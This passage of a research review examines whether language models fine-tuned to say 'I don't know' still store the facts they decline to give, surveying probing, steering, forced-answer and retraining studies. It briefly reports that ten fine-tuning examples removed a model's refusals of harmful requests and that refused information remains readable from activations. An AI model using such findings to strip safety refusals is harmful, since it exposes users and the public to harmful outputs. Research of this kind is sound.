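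The models also abstained selectively. On other problems from the same collections where "Unknown" was the correct answer, they chose it 85.1% of the time. They chose it more often when a proof needed more steps, although the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

### Was the answer in the reasoning?

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the right answer and then override it. To test this, they gave the models' written reasoning to a small classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Adding the "Unknown" option raised the classifier's error rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while the models' own accuracy fell by about 20 points. On this view, the option changed the models' final answers but barely affected the quality of their reasoning.

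That comparison covers all the problems, including those the models still answered. On the problems where they abstained, the classifier identified the right answer from 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite answer from 37.4%, which is no better than an even split, according to the study's appendix. The reasoning therefore does not reliably show that the models had found the answers they failed to give.

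One of the printed examples shows how hard this is to judge. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone, and the conclusion is that he is a thing and an iPhone. If "either" means he can't be both, Jack isn't a phone, so the conclusion is false. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning was only that Jack could be human, so the conclusion did not follow, and it answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as a refutation, but it shows only that the conclusion is unproved, because it leaves out the step that shows the conclusion is false. When given only two options, the model answered "False", perhaps because that was the closest option to "doesn't follow".

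Another example supports their view better. GPT-5.4-nano proved a conclusion from a chain of five facts when it had two options, gave up partway when "Unknown" was also available, and found a different proof when pressed. It could clearly solve the problem, but it had to work out the answer again, so the reasoning that ended in "Unknown" did not already contain the finished answer.

They examined three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer to show which words already score highly there. When the prompt offered "Unknown", that word gained on the two other answers mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The gain at the final layer was 11.7 on a logarithmic scale in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base version, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.6 in a version trained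 by reinforcement learning alone.

This shows where "Unknown" becomes the dominant answer, but not that the right answer was present in earlier layers. Ling and colleagues compared "Unknown" with the two other answers combined, and did not test whether the middle layers favoured the correct one. The final-layer reading was also similar for problems the model declined and for problems it got wrong even with two options. A rise in "Unknown" could therefore occur whether the model is withholding an answer or has none.

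The comparison suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the effect. Among Google's smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions also abstained more than the base versions. On FLD, false abstention rose by roughly one point for each point of accuracy gained from tuning. In the two larger models, the abstention gap mostly closed, while the gain in accuracy remained. Ling and colleagues suggest that tuning examples reward "I don't know" in the same way whether a problem is unanswerable or just hard, so smaller models learn to use it for both.

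These results are only weak evidence about recalled facts, because a logic problem supplies all its premises in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember them. The school science and medical questions depend much more on stored knowledge, but the models chose "Unknown" on those at most 2.5% of the time. The study does show that changing the prompt can cause a large amount of abstention without any change to the weights, and that reversing the prompt change brings back some correct answers.

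### Forcing answers from models trained to abstain

The most direct test would be to take a model after abstention fine-tuning, find the known questions it declines, and ask them again in a form that doesn't allow abstention. For recalled facts, Che and colleagues came closest to this test. When they forced their model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. But the model had learned to abstain through reinforcement learning and signalled its choice with one of two fixed tokens, which made the abstention easy to bypass.

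No published study appears to have done the same with models fine-tuned on written "I don't know" replies, the most common kind of abstention training. Cheng and colleagues sampled repeatedly but did not report separate results for the known questions that the model declined. Thakur and colleagues attribute much of Trust-Align's lost accuracy to abstentions on questions that other models answer correctly, but this doesn't show whether Trust-Align itself could still answer them. Researchers use forced choice on models trained to say "I don't know" about selected facts, but that training aims to remove the knowledge.

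Pan and colleagues' two-pass procedure could be used to test this. In the first pass, the model may decline to answer. In the second, they repeat only the questions it declined, with a new system prompt that doesn't let it decline. They applied this to 16 general-purpose models to estimate how well abstentions track errors. Cheng and colleagues' main model declined nearly 2,200 known questions, so a second pass would need only that many short replies, plus a similar number on questions the model never knew. The replies to those unknown questions would show how often it guesses correctly.

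On the second pass, a model that has learned to abstain with one fixed sentence may keep writing it whatever the system prompt says. If so, the researcher could begin the reply with "The answer is" and let the model continue, or offer a choice of answers. The model from before fine-tuning should get the same questions in the same form, because a list of options can help a model recognise an answer it could not have recalled.

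## Does the model still hold the answer internally while it abstains?

When a model declines to name the first US president, its activations may still encode the answer itself, meaning whatever distinguishes "George Washington" from "John Adams". They may also encode whether the model can answer the question. People often confuse these two kinds of information, but only the first is direct evidence that the model retains the answer. A model could lose the answer and still classify the question as one it can answer, or keep the answer and classify the question as too hard.

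### Ranking answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by using the model to score right and wrong candidate answers to a question. Their measure, *K*, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5 on average, and a *K* of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

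External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, such as its probability of writing a candidate answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has processed the question and the candidate together. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score does.

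The experiment covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, and it was higher for every model and every kind of question. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Among the external scores, the probability of "True" always did best, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

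One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the shared name seems to have misled Gemma.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
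| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. The probe scored it below 0.5, so a test that judged each answer separately against that cut-off would have rejected it along with all the others. However, both right answers contain the word "Volvo", which is also in the question, so a probe that merely favoured words from the question would produce the same ranking.

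The broader result doesn't depend on this example. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list themselves. The probe then ranked it first in about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions. Under a stricter definition, which also requires the model's probability of writing the right answer to be below 1%, the figure is 7.2%. Luck could explain some of these cases, but if the samples contained dozens of different wrong names, a random ranking would put the right one first only a few per cent of the time.

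The probe can also be used to estimate how much accuracy the models lose because they never produce these answers. With greedy decoding, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last gain, about eight points, comes from questions where the probe would have picked the right answer if the model had produced it.

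### Ranking in a model that abstains

This experiment did not study abstention, but its method would suit a model trained to abstain, because the researcher supplies the candidate answers and the model doesn't have to produce one. In the toy model from earlier, abstention multiplies the probability of every answer by (1 − *g*), where *g* is the chance of abstaining, so the answers keep the same order. If training has changed only abstention, *K* based on the probability of writing each answer stays the same, even at *g* = 0.999, where 50 samples would almost never include the right answer.

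This doesn't hold for scores adjusted for length, which researchers often use to avoid penalizing long answers. The adjusted score of an answer with *n* tokens is the *n*th root of its probability. At *g* = 0.999, a one-token answer's score falls to a thousandth of its old value, but a three-token answer's score falls only to a tenth. A long wrong answer could therefore overtake a short right one even if the model had forgotten nothing.

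Safety refusals, another way a model declines to answer, provide related evidence. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that information a model refuses to give can remain readable from its activations.

### Recognising a name

The sense of being able to answer seems to depend partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept.

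They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some directions were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest signals appeared in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity.

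Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals in the smaller chat model. When they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to this direction, it declined far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced abstention slightly and made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

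This signal is poor evidence that an answer survives. In the Wilson Brown case, raising it made the model answer even though there was no right answer to find. A model can also recognise a name without holding the particular fact that someone asks about, just as most people have heard of Michael Jordan but couldn't name his primary school.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model declines by default, but features that respond to familiar names switch this default off, and the model answers. (A feature is a unit of the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a concept.) If these features become active when the model lacks the fact, it can make up an answer. The researchers could make the model decline or hallucinate by changing the features directly.

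Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in a simplified replacement for the model, which only approximates the original, and then checked them by intervening in the model itself. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming the mechanisms are universal.

If other models work the same way, abstention fine-tuning could cause false abstentions without changing any stored facts. It might strengthen the default to abstain or weaken the signal that switches it off. Either change would suppress answers to many questions at once. However, neither study looked at how abstention fine-tuning affects the signal.

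### When abstention interrupts recall

The "unknown" signal may interfere with recalling the answer as well as with stating it. Ferrando and colleagues also traced how Gemma recalls a fact through its attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Early heads gather the pieces of a name at its last token, and later heads extract the fact and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the "unknown" direction made the later heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity, while adding the "known" direction made them attend more.

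A model that abstains may therefore stop before it has fully recalled the fact. The fact would still be in the weights, but the activations at the end of the question might contain little trace of it. A probe reading those activations would miss the fact, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that training had erased it. The toy model's assumption that abstention leaves the remaining answers unchanged would also be wrong. A strong "unknown" signal could lower accuracy on the questions the model still answers, even if training had erased nothing.

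It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Ferrando and colleagues used very large pushes, about twice the usual size of the activations, and natural abstention may disturb recall much less. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, forced answers stayed accurate, so recall was largely intact.

### What trained confidence measures

A more general representation of uncertainty may also affect abstention. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that predicted, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be right, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The same direction was active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It seems to represent that something is unknown rather than any particular answer.

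Training can strengthen such a signal, but the strengthened signal doesn't always measure whether the model is right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Across test topics excluded from training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while a probe read it from their activations afterwards.

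On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On questions farther from that data, it followed output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, even if that option is wrong. With *M* options, consistency is 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are.

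After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). In arithmetic, where the test questions were much more like the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later, and only the consistency tracking carried over to other subjects.

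Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors internally. The model in the earlier example, trained on texts in which Lincoln was the first president, would have high confidence of this kind because it had a settled answer, even though that answer was wrong.

The two signals should agree on known questions, because a model that answers a question correctly ten times out of ten is both accurate and consistent on it. Confidence should therefore be high whichever signal it follows, which makes false abstentions on these questions more puzzling. Abstention fine-tuning may weaken the signal, or the model may learn to abstain without using the signal properly. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the weights that Yax and colleagues added to produce the confidence score left the models unable to answer questions while those weights were active.

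Other internal measurements have the same limit. An and colleagues labeled training questions with a probe that predicts whether an answer will be right but doesn't identify the answer. Ling and colleagues tracked the word "Unknown" layer by layer, but their readings didn't show whether the right answer was there too.

### How to compute an abstention direction

An abstention direction is usually a difference between two averages. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B passages followed by questions, half of which the passage did not answer. They averaged the activations for each half and subtracted one average from the other:

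**v** = mean activation on unanswerable questions − mean activation on answerable questions.

To steer the model, they scaled **v** to length 1, multiplied it by a number α, and added the result to the activations while the model processed a new question. A positive α should make the model abstain more often, and a negative α less often. Each layer and token position gives a different **v**, so they tried them all and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", the word they had told the models to use.

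Researchers can also use the same direction to detect unanswerable questions, by setting a cut-off for how far a question's activations lie along **v**. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that this method detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. **v** is therefore a useful general signal of answerability, but because it works across unrelated questions, it cannot contain the answer to any one of them.

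A difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes the two groups, including irrelevant things such as topic and length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reduces this problem by using matched pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The direction computed from 64 such pairs changed abstention in Qwen3-4B more than one computed from unrelated sets of questions. It worked best in the middle layers, as the "unknown" signal did in Gemma.

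Even these pairs contrast a real name with an invented one. But when a model falsely abstains on a question about *Pride and Prejudice*, the name is familiar and the model once knew the answer.

To find what different reasons for abstaining have in common, Lim and colleagues computed separate directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises, then extracted the component that the three shared. This component accounted for more than half of the total variation among the directions in each of their three main models, so abstention has a common element but also differs depending on the reason for it.

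The table gives the share of questions that the models declined after steering. The ranges cover different models and benchmarks.

| Study and kind of question | After adding the direction | After subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues, answerable from the passage | 95.2% | 2.0% |
| Lavi and colleagues, not answerable from the passage | 96.8% | 19.4% |
| Lim and colleagues, answerable questions of three kinds | 78–100% | – |
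| Lim and colleagues, TriviaQA | 88–93% | – |
| Lim and colleagues, unanswerable questions of three kinds | – | 1–41% |

Lim and colleagues selected answerable questions on which the models did not already abstain and unanswerable ones on which they did, so the abstention rates started at 0% and 100%. Adding a random direction of the same size made the models decline at most 13% of the answerable questions from the three benchmarks. Subtracting a random direction had a larger effect than one might expect, reducing abstention on the unanswerable questions to between 56% and 95%. Evidently, any large disturbance can stop the models from abstaining on some questions.

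The TriviaQA result is the most relevant to trained abstention. The models went from answering all of the selected questions to declining about nine in ten, although their weights had not changed. A shift in the activations can therefore cause widespread abstention while the stored facts stay intact, but we don't know whether abstention fine-tuning produces the same shift.

When steered, Qwen3.5-9B both declined and attempted an answer in about 60% of its replies on the three benchmarks, for example by rejecting the question's premise and then giving a specific value. Lim and colleagues did not check whether these answers were right.

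### More answers, or more right answers?

Subtracting an abstention direction reliably makes models answer more, but most of these experiments don't measure whether the new answers are right. Lim and colleagues subtracted it on questions that have no right answer. Lavi and colleagues also tested answerable questions, but they report only how often the models abstained. Lowering abstention this way can also weaken safety refusals, which makes it a risky fix.

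Itai and colleagues did not grade the answers either, but one of their examples shows that such answers can be made up. They asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the real film *When We First Met*. The model at first said that it didn't recall her. After the researchers subtracted a related direction, it named an actress who does not exist.

Kumaran and colleagues report more encouraging results. When they steered Gemma 3 from low to high confidence, it answered many more questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from about 20% to about 50%. If the model kept its earlier answers, about half of the extra ones were right, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. By the guessing formula from earlier, it knew about a third of the extra answers. However, the steering itself caused much of the abstention at the low end, so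 the experiment partly restored answers that the researchers had just suppressed.

Sadeghi and Becker tested more directly whether steering retrieves facts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 factual questions and allowed them to say "I don't know". For each question, they took one greedy answer and five random samples. When the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, they classified the error as having a reachable answer. When none of the six replies was right, they classified the error as uncertain if at most two samples repeated the wrong greedy answer, and as confident if at least four did.

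They then steered the models toward "unknown". Each random direction in the table had the same side effect on unrelated text as the "unknown" direction.

| Effect of steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions | +44 points | +30 points | +18 points |
| The same, with a random direction | +7 points | +9 points | +1 point |
| Confident errors that became abstentions | +5 points | +4 points | +2 points |
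| Right answers that became abstentions | +7 points | +3 points | +1 point |
| Errors with a reachable answer that became right | 8 of 71 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 35 |
| The same, with a random direction | 4 of 71 | 2 of 33 | 3 of 35 |

The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages. The "unknown" direction affected abstention much more than a random one did, but it corrected about as many errors. Of the 139 errors with a reachable answer, it corrected 10 and random directions corrected 9. Sadeghi and Becker therefore attribute the corrections to near-ties.

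This explanation could apply to withheld answers too. If steering an abstaining model toward answering produces a few right answers, any disturbance might have produced them. Ruling this out requires a comparison with steering in random directions, and the grading has to cover wrong answers as well as right ones.

The study pushed the models toward abstention, which is an important limit for our purposes. The most relevant questions are those where the greedy reply was an abstention but a sample contained the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker put these in a separate category but did not try to recover the answers by steering away from "unknown".

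Their probe could still help find such questions. It read the activations at the end of the prompt and predicted whether any of the six replies would be right. When the comparison included abstentions, the probe did better in all three models than a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first answer token. In a model trained to abstain, a similar probe might identify which abstentions are worth investigating. Researchers would still have to rank candidate answers or force a reply to find out whether the model still holds the answer.

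### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares the same model before and after abstention fine-tuning. Gekhman et al., Sadeghi and Becker, Lavi et al., Itai et al., and Lim et al. drew their main results from existing instruction-tuned models. Those models' training may have included some abstention examples, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of such examples.

Ferrando and colleagues come closest to answering this. They found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had learned only to predict text, and these directions also controlled abstention in the chat version. Google's chat training included examples that encourage the model to decline when it would otherwise hallucinate, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training repurposed an existing signal. That is consistent with suppression, but chat training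 changes many other things, and the researchers did not check whether the chat model had kept the answers to particular questions.

A direct test would use known questions that a model declines after abstention fine-tuning. For each question, the original and fine-tuned models would get the same candidates, consisting of the right answer and some wrong answers sampled from the original model. Comparing *K* before and after training would show whether the fine-tuned model still ranks the right answer first. The external scores would be the probability of writing each candidate and the probability of "True", and the internal score would come from a separate probe for each model. Measuring *K* on questions that the original model never knew would show how high it can be without any knowledge of the fact.

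The researcher should also measure *K* twice, once with each candidate answer directly after the question and once with it after the words "The answer is", because abstention may interrupt recall. If the right answer ranks poorly in the first position but well in the second, the fact is still in the weights and the model was failing to recall it. If it ranks poorly in both positions and on every score, it is much more likely that the fact has been lost.

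Steering would need a new contrast to replace the one between real and invented names. The researcher could split the known questions into those the fine-tuned model declines and those it answers, and subtract the average activation on the second group from the average on the first. The original model knew the answers to both groups, so the difference should mostly reflect abstention, unless the fine-tuned model has forgotten more of the answers in the declined group.

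The last step would be to subtract this direction on a separate set of declined questions, grade the new answers, and compare them with answers produced by subtracting random directions. Cheng and colleagues' main model declined enough known questions that, even with half set aside to compute the direction, a ten-point difference in right answers between this direction and the random ones would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

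## Does a little further training bring the answers back?

A little further training probably brings many of the answers back, although the best evidence comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. Cheng and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat a second stage of training after teaching it to abstain. The resulting model answered 39.30% of all TriviaQA test questions correctly, compared with 28.57% for their main model, which had only the first stage.

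The first stage for this model was supervised fine-tuning on half of the data. The second was preference training on pairs of the model's replies to questions in the other half. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) − log π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)]).

Here *a* is the better reply and *b* the worse one, π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave that reply when the stage began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. On a known question, the loss falls whenever the right answer gains probability relative to abstaining. Supervised fine-tuning makes abstention less likely on known questions only indirectly, by making the answer more likely.

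The second stage was gentle. It made one pass through the pairs, compared with ten in the first stage, and its learning rate was 200 times smaller. The set of questions was large, though, at about 39,000.

The table also includes a version that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with a reward model to score the replies. All figures are percentages of the whole question set, and the columns for unknown questions are calculated from the published results.

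| Training | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, unknown but attempted | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, unknown but attempted | Invented entities, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, all the data | 28.57 | 8.76 | 15.93 | 21.36 | 98.01 |
| Supervised on half, then DPO | 39.30 | 16.36 | 20.91 | 29.75 | 98.08 |
| Supervised on half, then reinforcement learning | 35.90 | 14.38 | 23.13 | 33.27 | 92.66 |

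The gains suggest that the first stage suppressed the answers rather than erasing them, because the second stage did not teach the model the answers to the test questions. Those questions came from a separate part of TriviaQA, and the model itself had produced the correct answers in the pairs. If the first stage had erased the test answers, training the model to answer more often would have produced mostly wrong replies. The gain on Natural Questions also supports this explanation, because neither stage used questions from that collection.

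Some of the extra right answers were to unknown questions. If the supervised and DPO models were equally accurate on the unknown TriviaQA questions they attempted, the published totals imply that right answers to known questions rose by 3 to 8 points. That increase equals between a sixth and a little over two-fifths of the known questions the supervised model declined.

In some cases, the model also made more mistakes as it answered more questions. On Natural Questions, DPO raised the share of correct answers by 5 points, but the share of questions that the model either got wrong or needlessly declined also rose, from 30.1% to 33.5%. Most of that rise was probably wrong answers, since the model was answering more.

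### The missing starting score

As in the best-of-ten comparison, the starting points were unequal. The DPO model started from the version trained on half of the data, and that version's single-reply score is missing. Lighter abstention training could therefore account for some of the 10.7-point difference.

Choosing the best of ten replies from the half-trained model produced nearly as many right answers as DPO achieved with a single reply. This suggests that DPO may mostly have taught the model to give straight away the answers it had been giving only occasionally. If so, DPO would have brought back answers the model still had, but confirming this requires the missing score.

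Liang and colleagues make a proper before-and-after comparison, which shows that further training need not bring back withheld answers. They applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from supervised examples to abstain. Accuracy on answerable questions improved, but false abstentions rose slightly even though the reward penalised them, so the improvement must have come from better answers to the questions the model attempted.

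### Retraining on half of an old task

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a much cleaner recovery experiment on ordinary forgetting. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about people from this group, which added no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, which required it to learn new facts.

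Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The model had been trained on about 7,200 new questions by then, which seems far too few to erase hundreds of thousands of facts.

To find out whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Just after the collapse, retraining brought accuracy on the tested half back to nearly 100%. At the end of the last stage, after 62,500 steps, accuracy still reached 96% with retraining, compared with 11% without it. The researchers had assigned the attributes at random, so learning one person's birthplace gives almost no information about another's. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

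This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but the retraining used half of the old questions. That is at least 150,000, more than twenty times as many as the model saw during the collapse. The experiment doesn't show how few questions would have been enough.

Another of their experiments did use very few examples, though it tested safety refusals rather than recall of stored facts. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten more, which paired harmful requests with the refusals it used to give, brought the rate back to about 99%. Evidently, very few examples can change a model's policy on when to decline, and very few can restore it.

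Zheng and colleagues summarise their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where alignment means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. A product would fit their results better than a sum, because a model with all of the knowledge and almost none of the alignment scored about 10%. The toy model of abstention is also a product, (1 − *g*) times *p*.

They also compared the directions in which different stages of training moved the weights. The first 150 steps on the new people moved the weights within nearly the same space as the original question training, which the researchers interpret as undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in a largely separate space, especially in the layers nearest the input and in the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

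On this account, the lowest layers hold much of what the model learned about how to answer, so freezing them should limit the loss of accuracy on old questions. Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping training early raised final accuracy on those questions from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned over 99% of the new answers. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised final accuracy on the old questions to 77%.

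This result may not apply to abstention, for two reasons. The effect was weak when the new material covered only 20 or 200 people, so it depends on how much the model has to learn. Also, the model with the hidden facts gave wrong answers, whereas abstention fine-tuning teaches a model not to answer.

### One shift that hides many facts

Palit and colleagues used similar biographies to ask what hides the facts and whether more training, on new material alone, can reveal them. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. Some of the original people had answers from the first half and some from the second, while all the new people had answers from the second. If the new people all come from cities in that half, for example, the model starts naming those cities for everyone.

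This happens because training on one question also moves the activations for similar questions. In their simplified model, the error on a single new fact affects that fact's own activations with a weight of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of new facts. Whatever the errors have in common affects all the activations with a weight of α, which measures how similar the questions are. With α = 0.5 and *n* = 128, the values in their main simulations, the shared effect is 64 times as strong. It therefore moves the activations for all the old facts together long before the model has learned any particular new fact.

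This hides the old answers but leaves their order mostly intact. At its lowest point, one of the trained models recalled only 12% of the affected facts, but it still ranked the right answer above all the others in the same half for 86% of them. When the researchers subtracted the common change from the model's output scores, recall no longer collapsed.

Further training on the new people can undo the shift. Language models rescale their activations to a fixed size, so a large common component shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, this shrinking makes them harder to learn too, so training reduces the common component. In the version closest to a standard language model, recall of the old facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then fell to 75% as small changes to individual facts built up.

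The result was less clear in OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model trained on real text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model recalled, while training it on either invented people or real but obscure products. They also removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

| New facts, and training steps so far | Old facts recalled | Same, strongest direction removed | New facts recalled | Same, strongest direction removed |
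|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Some of the old facts returned during training on the invented people. None returned during training on the real products, although removing one direction showed that many were still there. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift keeps helping with the new questions and training does not reverse it. This is plausible but not settled, because they tested only one pretrained model and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

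If this is right, answers hidden by abstention training probably won't usually return by themselves. All the unknown questions in such a training set have the same target, "I don't know", so shifting towards that reply stays useful however long training lasts. The known questions in the set favour answering instead, and the balance between these two effects may vary. Che and colleagues' larger model, though, started answering again after about 6,000 steps of the same reinforcement learning.

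In the first 30 or so steps of training on unrelated facts, before the collapse, OLMo's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. It had initially got 54 of the 422 questions wrong. On 47 of those, it already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, but some other continuation of the sentence ranked higher still. The training made it more likely to state an answer. Every old fact it newly got right in this phase was one of the 47, so the training had brought out answers that the model already ranked above the other possible answers.

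The other result comes from the simplified model, where Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 affected old facts into the new training and measured recall of the rest. When recall was at its lowest, the mixing raised it from 17% to 50%. By the end of training, it raised recall only from 54% to 62%. Practising some facts therefore helps the others when a common shift is hiding them all, but does little once the facts have been lost individually.

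The two groups disagree about where in the network the change occurred. Palit and colleagues removed only 2% of the common shift by restoring the input embeddings to their earlier values, but 84% by restoring the weights that determine what information the attention heads pass between tokens. In the more standard version of their model, those weights and the ordinary processing layers each accounted for about half. Zheng and colleagues used different methods, comparing directions of change and freezing whole layers. Still, it would be premature to use either study to choose which layers to repair in an abstaining model.

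### How little it takes to change the decision

Li and Gu made Qwen3-4B abstain far more often with ten training updates on a single payphone problem that was missing a price. They gave the model no correct answer and no label marking the problem as unanswerable. At each update, the model wrote 32 replies, and a frozen copy of it, instructed to abstain if the problem was unanswerable, computed its own probabilities for each next token in those replies. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model learned to respond without the instruction as it already did with it.

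Training mostly changed how the model responded to a missing premise, and had much less effect on whether it noticed one. Li and Gu trained probes on the original model's activations to tell complete problems from incomplete ones. The probes averaged 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the model's written reasoning identified the gap, the model still answered 42.7% of the time before training and 4.5% afterwards.

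The improvement depended on the price being missing. The model's overall success rate stayed at about 66% after training on the same problem with the price included, compared with 87% after training on the incomplete version. The prompt didn't have to involve arithmetic, since training on a request for "a clear and concise answer to a general question", with no question attached, raised the rate to 83%.

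This training moves the model towards abstaining, so it shows how easily the decision to answer or abstain shifts, not whether withheld facts come back. The probes detect missing premises and don't measure whether the model still stores an answer. The training also raised false abstentions on answerable problems, which recovery would have to reverse, from 0% to 3.2%. Li and Gu found that longer training raised them further on difficult science questions, where the model's lack of knowledge can resemble missing information in the problem.

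Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, saw a similar shift after fine-tuning that reduced abstention. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary question answering, which made it abstain much less often, and then restored much of the lost abstention with 60 updates on abstention examples. Probes fitted to the model before fine-tuning still distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones afterwards. But retraining the model to abstain cut its accuracy on the ordinary questions from 30.65% to 27.05%, possibly because it declined some that it could answer.

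Further training can also make a model more likely to answer when that isn't the goal. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 and found that reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following made it less likely to abstain when it should. Recovery might therefore take as little training as Li and Gu used, or happen as a side effect of other training. But a model that answers more unanswerable questions has not recovered any known answers, because those questions have no right answer.

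### A recovery experiment for abstaining models

No published study appears to have taken a model after ordinary abstention fine-tuning, trained it briefly to answer again, and tested it on other known questions that it had been declining. This experiment would need only modest changes to Cheng and colleagues' setup. The test set could be the known test questions that their main model declined. The brief training would use other known questions that the model declines, each paired with an answer the original model gave. The researcher would exclude training questions that share a name or an answer with a test question, because they could reteach a lost fact.

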